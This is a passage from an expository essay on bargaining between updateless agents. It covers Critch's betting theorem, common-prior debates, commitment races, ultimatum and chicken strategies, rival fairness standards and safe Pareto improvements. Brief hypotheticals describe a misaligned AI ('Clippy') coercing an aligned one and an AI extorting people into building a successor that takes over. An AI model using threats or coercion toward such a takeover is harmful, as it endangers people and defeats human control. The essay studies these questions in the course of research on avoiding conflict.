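- the whole cake to Bob: 0.1 × 30 = 3

Alice gets it. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. It splits the cake whatever its colour if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it favours the same person every time. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it is indifferent between two of the options, but Critch and Russell prove that this doesn't help.)

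The weights also carry over from one decision to the next. Suppose the robot divides a cake on each of three days, and Alice and Bob each apply their earlier beliefs to every cake independently. After two red cakes, Alice's weight is about 0.99. If the third is green, her weight falls only to 0.9, so she still gets the cake. Bob would have agreed to this in advance, even though it looks unfair to him. Settling each cake by its own colour is worth 27 a day to each of them, but giving the third cake to whoever has been right more often is worth about 29.2, because each is 97 percent sure of being that person.

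Critch and Russell note that the players must stay willing to honour the agreement after its bets are settled. By the third day, an updateful Bob has lost two cakes and expects to lose the next, so he would like to renegotiate. An updateless Bob keeps to the policy for the same reason he pays in counterfactual mugging.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy that serves Alice alone is also Pareto-optimal, and so are some policies that leave a player worse off than walking away. In the last row of the trade table, both players think heads is 90 percent likely. With equal weights, the rule has Alice pay on heads, since that costs her $1 and gives Bob $3, and Bob pay on tails. This maximizes the total gain, but Alice expects to lose $0.60. In the button game, both buttons score 50 with equal weights, so the rule doesn't choose between them. Giving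 either player slightly more weight decides which button they press.

### Betting with influence

Critch describes his machine as settling bets between the players. Demski applied this idea to a group of superrational agents that have somehow agreed on a joint policy, and worked out how large the bets are.

Critch's rule gives the same result as a betting pool in which each agent bets all its influence on the possible outcomes, in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. The agents then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the actual outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob begin with 0.5 each. Alice bets 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, they split the pot in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05, so Alice gets 0.9 and Bob gets 0.1. The payoffs are the same as under the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to bet.

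Demski found this strange because the usual reason for following the Kelly criterion, that each doubling of one's wealth is worth the same amount, doesn't apply to influence. In the cake example, Alice gets the whole cake at any weight above 2/3, so raising her weight from 0.7 to 0.9 does nothing for her, while a small change around 2/3 makes a large difference. A selfish agent should take such thresholds into account when betting. Demski concluded that the agents are betting for the common good, because this keeps the group's policy Pareto-optimal.

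A commenter replied that Alice and Bob don't have to be altruistic to accept the bet. If half a cake were worth more than 27, each would rather split the cake than bet, and Critch's rule also switches to splitting at 27.

But an agent who accepts a bet may still gain by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and asks Alice and Bob for their beliefs. Alice claims to think both colours equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent, and she still gets all of it. If the cake is green, her weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36 percent. This is just above the threshold of 1/3, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By Alice's real beliefs, the lie raises her expected payoff from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. By Bob's beliefs, his falls from 27 to 18.

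| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents prefer honest betting to no betting, as the commenter argued, but each gains by shading their stake, as Demski's point about thresholds would suggest. Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems his framework leaves open. Agents that can read each other's code might be able to check each other's reported beliefs, if a prior can be read from code.

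### Agreement for opposite reasons

Whichever colour turns up, the robot gives one person a whole cake, worth 30, when splitting it would have given each person 20, for a total of 40. Alice gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3, so no single probability makes the bet a good deal for both.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind carries no weight. His example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the old way of life gone and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks an outsider deciding whether to pay for the bridge learns nothing from the fact that everyone wants it, because the two groups have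 opposite reasons. He doesn't assume that anybody is irrational or claim that the outsider should oppose the bridge.

Voting rules can produce the same effect. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Both groups would welcome a two-thirds majority rule, although at least one group is wrong about the voters.

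Mongin's objection applies to an observer who judges on behalf of everyone, and Alice and Bob don't need an observer's approval to bet. The objection matters more to whoever builds the agents or is affected by the results. If a designer adds up the 27 units that each agent expects, the total benefit appears to be 54, but the cake will yield only 30.

The trade between heads and tails is better because one player pays $1 and the other gets $3, so they gain $2 between them however the coin lands. If Alice thinks heads is 10 percent likely and Bob thinks it is 90 percent likely, they expect to gain $5.20 in total, which is $3.20 more than they will get. But the trade would still be worth making if both came to think the coin was fair.

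Giving the observer beliefs of its own does not avoid the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts a result that Hylland and Zeckhauser reached in 1979 and Mongin developed in the 1990s. Suppose the individuals disagree about probabilities, and the observer must maximise expected utility with one set of probabilities and one utility function. If it also respects every unanimous preference, it becomes a kind of dictatorship, copying some individual's beliefs or values. Critch's policy avoids this only because it never adopts one set of probabilities, and keeps each player's beliefs tied to that player's utility.

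Mongin considers a narrower principle, which respects agreement only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This would exclude the cake bet and the bridge, but it could still respect a mistaken agreement, as he shows with an urn that holds mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Both answer "odd", because each has drawn a white ball and thinks the other probably drew a black one. Two white balls were drawn, so both are wrong.

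If one ball in ten is white, someone who drew white thinks an odd total 90 percent likely, and someone who drew black thinks it only 10 percent likely. Both people sincerely and reasonably believe the total is odd, so both must have drawn white. The total is therefore two, and the observer should be certain that it is even. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a related difficulty that also arises when people have different private information, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance.

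Even people who accept the same range of probabilities can support a decision for opposite reasons. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians agree that a probability lies between 20 and 80 percent. Both support a reform, but each finds it attractive at a different point in that range.

### Whose veil of ignorance?

This would matter less if rational agents could be expected to start from the same prior, but Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that updateless agents can't count on it. An updateless agent coordinates with itself from behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's term for the standpoint from which he wanted a whole society to choose. But each agent has to construct its own veil, and it can't find out what the other agents' veils are like while it stays behind its own.

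The clones who became guard and inmate cooperated because each gave itself an even chance of being in either role. Mutual cooperation remains the best policy as long as each puts its chance of being the guard between 20 and 80 percent, so small differences between their priors do no harm. But separate designers might give the guard a prior with a 90 percent chance of being the guard, and the inmate a prior with a 90 percent chance of being the inmate. The guard's best policy is then for guards to defect and inmates to cooperate, which is worth 4.9 under its prior, against 3.9 for mutual cooperation. The inmate's best policy is the reverse, so both defect, each believing it has acted impartially.

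Demski thinks it is reasonable to assume a common prior within one agent but sees no good reason to assume one between agents. The assumption often works for people because they have learned a lot about the same world over a long time. Going behind the veil means setting that learning aside. If agents learned to be updateless, as he suggests, they would build their veils from experience, so the veils would be more likely to match.

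Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, note that economists usually defend the assumption of similar priors in much the same way, by arguing that enough shared observations will remove disagreement. Their model has two people with different priors who watch the same endless series of signals. Earlier work had shown that such people come to agree if they are certain how to interpret the signals. But if they are even slightly uncertain, large disagreements can last forever.

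Updateless agents have a further difficulty, because their different priors still matter after they agree on the facts. Once the cake is on the table, Alice and Bob agree about its colour, but their weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, because those depend on what each expected before looking.

### The economists' dispute

A common prior rules out some disagreements. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. If Alice shares Bob's prior and hears that he thinks red is only 10 percent likely, she has to conclude that he has seen something she hasn't, and revise her own estimate. He has to do the same when he hears her estimate.

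Critch assumes that his players know each other's beliefs in this sense and still disagree, so by Aumann's theorem they can't have a common prior. Critch notes that if Bob's confidence in green came from evidence rather than his prior, Alice might offer him some of her influence in exchange for that evidence.

The theorem doesn't establish whether rational agents must share a prior. Aumann later argued that they must, because rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any difference must come from what they have observed (summarised in Hanson 2006). Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept this about probabilities when they would never accept it about tastes. Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility derives probabilities and utilities separately for each person. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on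 Aumann's Bayesian View*, also criticised the common prior assumption.

Some critics doubted that the common prior assumption made sense. They worried that in many situations there was never an earlier stage at which the players held a prior. On this view, the players only have their current beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the economist adds the prior. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) tries to answer this worry. The worry has less force for updateless agents, because they use their priors to choose what to do.

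*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" if agents don't share a prior. Critch's theorem is one counterexample to that claim, since it constrains joint policies whatever the two priors are.

Hanson offers a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. Suppose Alice learns that some process gave her a prior that favours red and gave Bob one that favours green, and that it could as easily have done the opposite. If the process had nothing to do with the colour of cakes, she has no reason to trust her prior over his. Hanson shows that agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. But this argument only works if Alice lets facts about her prior's origin count against it. An updateless agent judges everything by its prior, so it would do this only if that prior already allowed for its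 own arbitrariness. Bob's prior would have to do so in the same way.

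## Can refusing unfair demands prevent a clash?

Different priors and early commitments can each leave two agents with incompatible demands. But committing early helps an agent only if the one that commits later gives in, as Kokotajlo's cowards do. In the discussion under *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky replied that capable agents won't give in. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they face a commitment. If unfair commitments bring no benefit, agents have no reason to rush into them and can think for as long as they like.

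Yudkowsky began work on timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, and suspected they could work out something better. He recommends the same doubt about stories in which two such agents divide $10 and the one that commits first in logical time gets $9. He finds these stories especially doubtful if the agent with less computing power is supposed to win.

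### Accepting some of the time

In the one-shot ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a split of $10. If she accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A reference article, *ultimatum game*, uses it to compare decision theories. A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 because refusing would get her nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. An updateless responder can get $9 from a proposer who reads her policy and best-responds to it, by refusing anything lower. He offers $9 because he would rather have $1 than nothing.

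If both agents are updateless, each may try to be the stubborn one, and then both get nothing. The article says nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible theory, and it offers an informal suggestion from Yudkowsky instead.

Suppose Ann is the responder and thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepted every lower offer, a proposer who foresaw this would offer less. If she refused them all, two agents who disagreed by one cent about what was fair would get nothing. So she accepts unfair offers at random, just rarely enough that making them doesn't pay. When the proposer wants to keep d dollars, and d is more than 5, she accepts with a probability just under

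5/d

which gives him just under $5 on average. The table compares this rule with figures for human responders from the article.

| Proposer keeps | Ann accepts just under | Ann's average | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepts | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
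| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

The formula doesn't depend on when the proposer settled on his demand. If he committed to keeping $9 long before Ann started thinking, she still accepts with a probability a little less than 5/9, so he gets a little less than $5 on average. He would have done better to offer her $5, so he has no reason to commit early.

People refuse low offers more often than the rule requires. The article suggests they may be making up for softer responders. Suppose Ann accepts $3 offers 70 percent of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, while softer responders accept them 90 percent of the time, which earns him $6.30. If he can't tell the two kinds apart, offering $3 earns him more than an even split once more than one responder in 14 is soft. If half were soft, Ann and the other firm responders would have to cut their acceptance rate to about 53 percent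 to prevent this.

The rule also needs an exception for things that nobody chose. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field's harvest because it is unfairly small. People seem to recognise this, since they are much more likely to accept $2 if the experimenter doesn't let the proposer offer more. The exception doesn't cover a robot that somebody designed to refuse anything below $9. The article recommends that a proposer facing such a robot offer it $9 at most 55 percent of the time. Otherwise any agent could get $9 by rewriting itself as a simple program.

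### Refusing in chicken

The same rule works in chicken. Suppose Bob has committed to going straight. Ann thinks they should have used a shared coin, which is worth 0 to each of them. If she goes straight with probability t, their average payoffs are

Bob: (1 − t) − 10t = 1 − 11t

Ann: −(1 − t) − 10t = −1 − 9t

At t = 1/11, or about 9 percent, Bob gets 0 on average from committing, the same as from the coin. At any higher probability, committing leaves him with a loss. Ann gets about −1.82 on average, compared with −1 if she always swerves and −10 if she never does. So she gives up about 0.82 to remove Bob's reason to commit.

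The worse a crash would be, the less often Ann needs to refuse. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −C, she needs to go straight only with probability 1/(C + 1), and her average payoff is −2C/(C + 1). When C is 100, she goes straight about 1 percent of the time and averages about −1.98. Her average never falls below −2, however bad the crash, but in the rare game that ends in one, she still gets −C.

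An updateless Ann adopts this rule only if her prior favours it. Suppose that, among the opponents who would go straight against a driver who gives way, a share w respond to the policy they foresee. They agree to the coin if Ann refuses some of the time, and they swerve if she never gives way. The rest go straight whatever her policy is.

| Ann's policy | Opponent who responds | Opponent who doesn't | Best when w is |
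|---|---|---|---|
| Always give way | −1 | −1 | below 45% |
| Refuse slightly more than one time in 11 | 0 | about −1.82 | 45% to 89% |
| Never give way | 1 | −10 | above 89% |

Occasional refusal is much easier to justify than never giving way. But if Ann is nearly certain that her opponents will respond to her, bullying them is her best policy given her prior. Expecting enough of them to refuse her in the same way would stop her, but her own decision to be fair doesn't give her a reason to expect that.

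Refusing can also look irrational when a policy of refusal has failed to deter the threat. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man on a desert island whose companion forces him to work by threatening to blow them both up. The man visibly becomes someone who ignores threats, which makes the threat useless and ends his slavery. But one day the companion forgets this and makes the usual threat to get a coconut. The man refuses and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse on that occasion. Updateless decision theory doesn't judge the two separately, here or in counterfactual mugging. Ann's partial refusals make such an accident less likely, but she still has to refuse some threats she knows are real.

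### Trying a fair policy first

Refusal is wasteful if the other agent would have agreed to something fair. One participant in the forum debates about updatelessness therefore proposed a program for playing chicken that first tries to agree with its opponent on a joint policy both consider fair, such as a coin flip. It refuses only if this fails, perhaps because their ideas of fairness are incompatible or because the opponent has committed to going straight.

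In the fallback, Ann's program calculates what Bob would have got under the policy she considers fair. It keeps his expected payoff below that amount by a small penalty, while getting as much as it can for Ann. If the fair payoff is 0, the penalty is 0.1 and Bob has committed to going straight, her program goes straight 10 percent of the time. On average, he gets −0.1 and she gets −1.9. If both drivers submit this program and both consider it fair to decide by coin flip, they get 0 each on average, and neither can gain by switching to a program that always goes straight.

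The participant hoped that agents that refuse unfair demands would have no reason to avoid learning about each other, because learning that Bob has committed doesn't force Ann to swerve. But the first step works only if both programs recognise the same policies as fair.

### Two standards of fairness

Dividing $10 hides this difficulty because the players are in the same position and an equal split is the obvious choice. In less symmetrical games, two reasonable standards can give different answers. Suppose Ann and Bob have to agree on one of two plans. Plan X is worth 1 to Ann and ½ to Bob, while plan Y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob. If they fail to agree, both get 0, which is their disagreement point. They can also choose between the plans by lottery. If they pick plan X with probability u₁, Ann expects u₁ and Bob expects

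u₂ = 1 − u₁/2

Ann uses John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is u₁(1 − u₁/2), which rises until u₁ reaches 1, so they should choose plan X, which gives Ann 1 and Bob ½.

Bob uses the solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. It gives each player the same fraction of the highest payoff that player could have got. That maximum is 1 for both, so their payoffs should be equal. Setting u = 1 − u/2 gives u = 2/3, so they should pick plan X two times in three and get 2/3 each.

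Neither standard is obviously wrong. Both give the players equal shares when their positions are symmetrical, waste nothing, and don't depend on the units used for each player's utility. Nash also required that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen leave the result unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that improving a player's options not make that player worse off. So Ann can sincerely claim 1 while Bob sincerely claims 2/3. But if she gets 1, he can get at most ½, so if both insist, they get nothing.

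Ann and Bob can do better by refusing only some of the time. If Ann proposes plan X, Bob thinks she is asking for 1 when she should get 2/3, so he accepts with probability just under 2/3. On average, Ann gets about 2/3 and Bob about 1/3. If Bob proposes his lottery, Ann thinks he is asking for 2/3 when he should get 1/2, so she accepts with probability just under 3/4. Each then gets about 1/2 on average.

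In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than under the bargain it considers fair. Suppose two players get 8 each without a deal. One thinks they should get 12 each, while the other thinks the fair split is 11 for the first player and 13 for the second. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each still thinks the other was unreasonable, but neither has profited by it, because both get less than under either split. To find such a deal, each player lists bargains that are increasingly unfair to that player and also increasingly bad for the other, and they look for one that both can accept.

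Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get the share the other considers fair. Ann then gets 2/3 and Bob gets 1/2. They can arrange this by choosing plan X with probability 2/3, plan Y with probability 1/6 and no plan with probability 1/6.

Under Armstrong's rule, Ann can't gain by claiming more, because her claim affects only Bob's payoff. But she can also lower his payoff without lowering her own. Commenters worried about agents that are slightly spiteful, or that break ties in whatever way hurts the other player most. Yudkowsky's version deters such agents, because they can lower the other player's payoff further only by accepting less themselves. For example, each player could reduce the other's share by a tenth of the amount by which their own payoff falls short of their claim. The last row of the table shows the result.

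| How they settle | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept Ann's standard | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both accept Bob's standard | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both insist on their own claims | 0 | 0 |
| Ann proposes and Bob sometimes refuses | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Bob proposes and Ann sometimes refuses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each gets what the other considers fair for them | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a penalty of one tenth | 0.65 | 0.46 |

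Armstrong's compromise gives Ann what she would have got under Bob's standard, so holding out gained her nothing and lowered Bob's payoff by 1/6. Bob's insistence likewise gained him nothing and lowered Ann's by 1/3. They accept these losses to avoid rewarding exaggerated claims. Some loss may be unavoidable because, as *ultimatum game* notes, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without giving players a reason to lie about their utilities.

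The waste grows quickly as the agents' claims overlap more. In an example from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, two agents divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51 percent before seeing the other's commitment. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus half a percent for every percent its own share falls below 51. Each ends up with 47 percent. If both claimed 60 percent under the same kind of rule, each would keep only 20 percent, and if both claimed two-thirds, nothing would be left. The proposal relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's claims well enough to keep the overlap small.

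Whether a penalty works also depends on the other side's alternatives. Yudkowsky describes a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by supplying only half as many paperclips. The buyer loses nothing if another seller will supply the other half on the same terms.

The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles* formalises and generalises the 2013 scheme. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. Like the original, it starts from the players' standards of fairness and works out how the players should use them. Yudkowsky had started the 2013 scheme from what he called a "magical" definition of a fair outcome, and he hoped that knowing how to use such a definition would help in finding one.

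### Opponents who don't respond

Kokotajlo agreed with most of Yudkowsky's reply. An agent that refuses unfair demands at a cost to itself isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, so it isn't one of the cowards in his argument. But he doubted that the AI systems people build will be like this. Their designers might use a textbook theory that tells agents to best-respond, or a system might pick up bad bargaining habits from its surroundings while still immature. Simple consequentialism also works well for an agent acting alone. By the time a simple consequentialist can rewrite itself, it may already be thinking about commitment races and be in one.

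He also conceded that refusing protects an agent less than it might seem. He defines exploitation as the other side profiting, so an agent that never lets bullies profit can't be exploited. But it can still get hurt if the bully has already committed to carrying out the threat. The bully may have committed when it had good reason to think that most of its victims would give in.

Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic. He thinks few agents will start out as pure consequentialists, because evolution or learning will have given most of them some defence against bullies, and bullies gain less when more of their targets fight back. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. A commenter was less optimistic because people often give in to threats, and AI systems that learn from people might do the same.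 The commenter also thought an AI's demands could be much worse than a human's. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, but an AI could demand that its victims build another AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over.

Martín Soto, the researcher who described the trade-off between learning and bargaining position, challenged the idea that refusing unfair offers deters them. Ann's rule makes sense if Bob best-responds to it, but Bob can try to make Ann respond to him instead. Suppose he proposes the split and thinks he deserves $6. He reads her code and offers her $4 if she would always accept it, and $1 otherwise. Ann gets about $0.56 on average if she keeps her rule and $4 if she adopts his standard. She therefore has the same reason to respect Bob's standard as he has to respect hers.

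Bob risks very little by trying this. Ann's rule gives him just under $5 on average when he offers $1, compared with exactly $5 when he makes a fair offer. The attempt is worth making if there is any real chance that she will adapt to him and let him keep $6. Ann could increase his risk by accepting $1 less often, but then she would lose more whenever he didn't back down.

Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would compete to be more sophisticated than each other in this way. He expects them to act so that neither gains by outdoing the other, as long as both are sophisticated enough to see the point. He would refuse every offer below $9 from an opponent who insisted on playing such a game, whatever level of sophistication the opponent chose. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow this policy, but asked why most of them would. The idea that nobody should profit from being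 more sophisticated is a standard of fairness, and other agents may not share it. For example, a new superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will best-respond to what they find, which would give it good reason to be stubborn.

### Why would they share a standard?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) examines the same proposal, which he calls the Fair Policy. An agent that follows it makes a fair demand and is more likely to reject an unfair demand the more unfair it is. He argues that even if all fair-minded agents agreed on what is fair, the policy would reliably prevent conflict only under one of two assumptions.

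One is that nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the Fair Policy. If agents commit before they can communicate, he thinks such wide adoption requires them to use the same decision procedure and to reason that by choosing the Fair Policy they make their counterparts choose it too. Accepting the same decision theory isn't enough, because two updateless agents may still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts in their calculations, as the agents in the prisoner's dilemma did when they approximated the same ideal theory.

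Competition won't necessarily remove these differences by favouring the most effective way to bargain, because, as DiGiovanni points out, what works depends on the other bargainers. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will have learned to demand a lot, while one that has mostly met stubborn agents will have learned to be careful. Both may be highly capable and still clash when they meet. They may also face their most important negotiations before they are good at bargaining.

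The other assumption is that the counterpart will choose its policy in response to the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni asks why an agent should be confident of this when it refuses to adapt its own policy to its counterpart's. It refuses to avoid being exploited, and the counterpart may refuse for the same reason. He writes that if two updateless agents both ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are basically playing simultaneous chicken again, with priors that may differ.

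DiGiovanni raises another objection to Yudkowsky's 2013 compromise, which both sides must agree to use. He imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down, partly because a conflict would be so damaging. If they agree to the compromise, a clash becomes less damaging, so Friendly may demand more. Clippy therefore refuses to take part.

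The game of chicken shows how this could happen. Suppose Friendly thinks Clippy is 70 percent likely to swerve. With a crash payoff of −10, Friendly should swerve, because going straight is better only if that probability is above 90 percent. But if the compromise would raise the crash payoff to −2, Friendly's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for going straight and −0.3 for swerving, so Friendly goes straight. If Clippy has already decided to go straight, it gets 1 without the compromise, because Friendly swerves, and −2 with it, because they crash.

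Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have without the compromise. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which DiGiovanni thinks may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment. He thinks the most promising remedy, though not a complete one, is safe Pareto improvements, which change how a game is played without leaving anyone worse off.

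DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. But he thinks others are too confident in this conclusion, since agents with unusual values or priors may still think an aggressive demand is worth the risk.

Dai also doubted that Yudkowsky had found a general solution. Dai had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it just as plausible that agents would keep trying to outwit each other, with some racing and some trading. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he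 had been describing properties a solution should have, and had no way to derive one from first principles.

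## Can agents make incompatible commitments less costly?

Clippy turned down Yudkowsky's compromise because a milder crash would have made Friendly bolder. Suppose Friendly could prove that it would keep deciding as if a crash were worth −10. It would then swerve as before, and Clippy would lose nothing by agreeing to make crashes milder. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, in which agents replace a harmful conflict with a less harmful one but bargain exactly as they would have anyway, so none of them ends up worse off, however the original conflict would have turned out.

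### A war without armies

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or give it up, and can send an army or only the country's leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the other country −5, so both commissions send armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

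The countries don't know what their commissions will do, and they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own. But they can agree in advance to forbid armies. They also tell the commissions to treat two unarmed demands as if they led to war, perhaps by cutting the commissions' pay accordingly. Each cell gives Aliceland's payoff first:

| | With armies | Without armies | What the unarmed commissions must pretend |
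|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without them, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

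The agreement wouldn't be safe without the pretence. If the commissions used the real payoffs in the middle column, demanding the desert would always be the best response, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. Without the agreement, Aliceland might have got the desert to itself, for a payoff of 2, so disarming could leave it worse off.

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. With armies, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average, compared with 1 without armies. The countries don't have to know these figures to agree not to use armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that nobody can put probabilities on what the commissions will do, so they look for changes that leave nobody worse off whatever the commissions do.

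Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army and get 5. So each country tells its commission to play the unarmed game if the other country has given the same instruction, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. A country that gives any other instruction gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players in a program game can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each player at least what it could get against a hostile opponent.

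### Do the demands stay the same?

The guarantee depends on the commissions making the same demands in both games. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two assumptions. First, the commissions never choose an action if another is better whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

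Either assumption can fail. Removing inferior actions may change how the commissions play if they can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. Names may also affect play if players settle on an option because it stands out. A commission may also find it hard to fear a meeting of two leaders as much as a war. If Aliceland's commission still demands the desert a quarter of the time, but Bobbesia's becomes bolder and demands it more than half the time, Aliceland averages less than the 0.75 it would have got with armies.

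Insisting on safety also rules out some attractive agreements. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the players are equally likely to end up with 4 and 0 or with 0 and 4, so each expects 2. They could agree to take 3 each, but the player who would have got 4 would be worse off, so the agreement isn't safe. No safe agreement gives both players an average of 3.

In other games, players can choose among several safe improvements. Suppose the countries could also disarm on terms that gave Aliceland the desert whenever both demanded it. Aliceland would prefer those terms, and Bobbesia would prefer the original ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that this brings back a bargaining problem. They suggest that a player can accept whichever version the other side demands, unless a further safe improvement on it is possible. Even Aliceland's terms would spare Bobbesia a war.

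The countries therefore don't need a shared prior or a shared standard of fairness, but they do need binding instructions that both can read. Some arrangements require less than this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that the other side can check only after the game, including promises not to take certain actions. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe players who disarm in steps, each giving up another option only after verifying that the other has given one up.

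Sometimes only one player has to bind itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource and must also choose between two projects. The first robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary, and adjust its goals so that the choice between the projects looks the same as before. The second robot's owner doesn't have to change anything.

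### Programs that renegotiate

Updateless agents assign probabilities to what others will do, because they use a prior to choose their policies. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether such players would want safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their model, each player submits the program it expects to do best, given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other player's program.

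In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both owners get 0. Suppose each owner expects the other's program to insist on the other owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. Each owner's best reply is then to submit a program that never gives way, so the programs choose different slots and both owners get 0.

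A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default and adds a procedure for avoiding waste:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, it proposes an outcome that is better for at least one player and worse for neither.
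4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise both play their defaults.

Here both programs could propose slot 3, giving each owner 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never lowers its expected payoff by turning its program into a renegotiation program, provided it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. The player gets the same payoff as it would have without renegotiation if the proposals don't match, and at least that much if they do.

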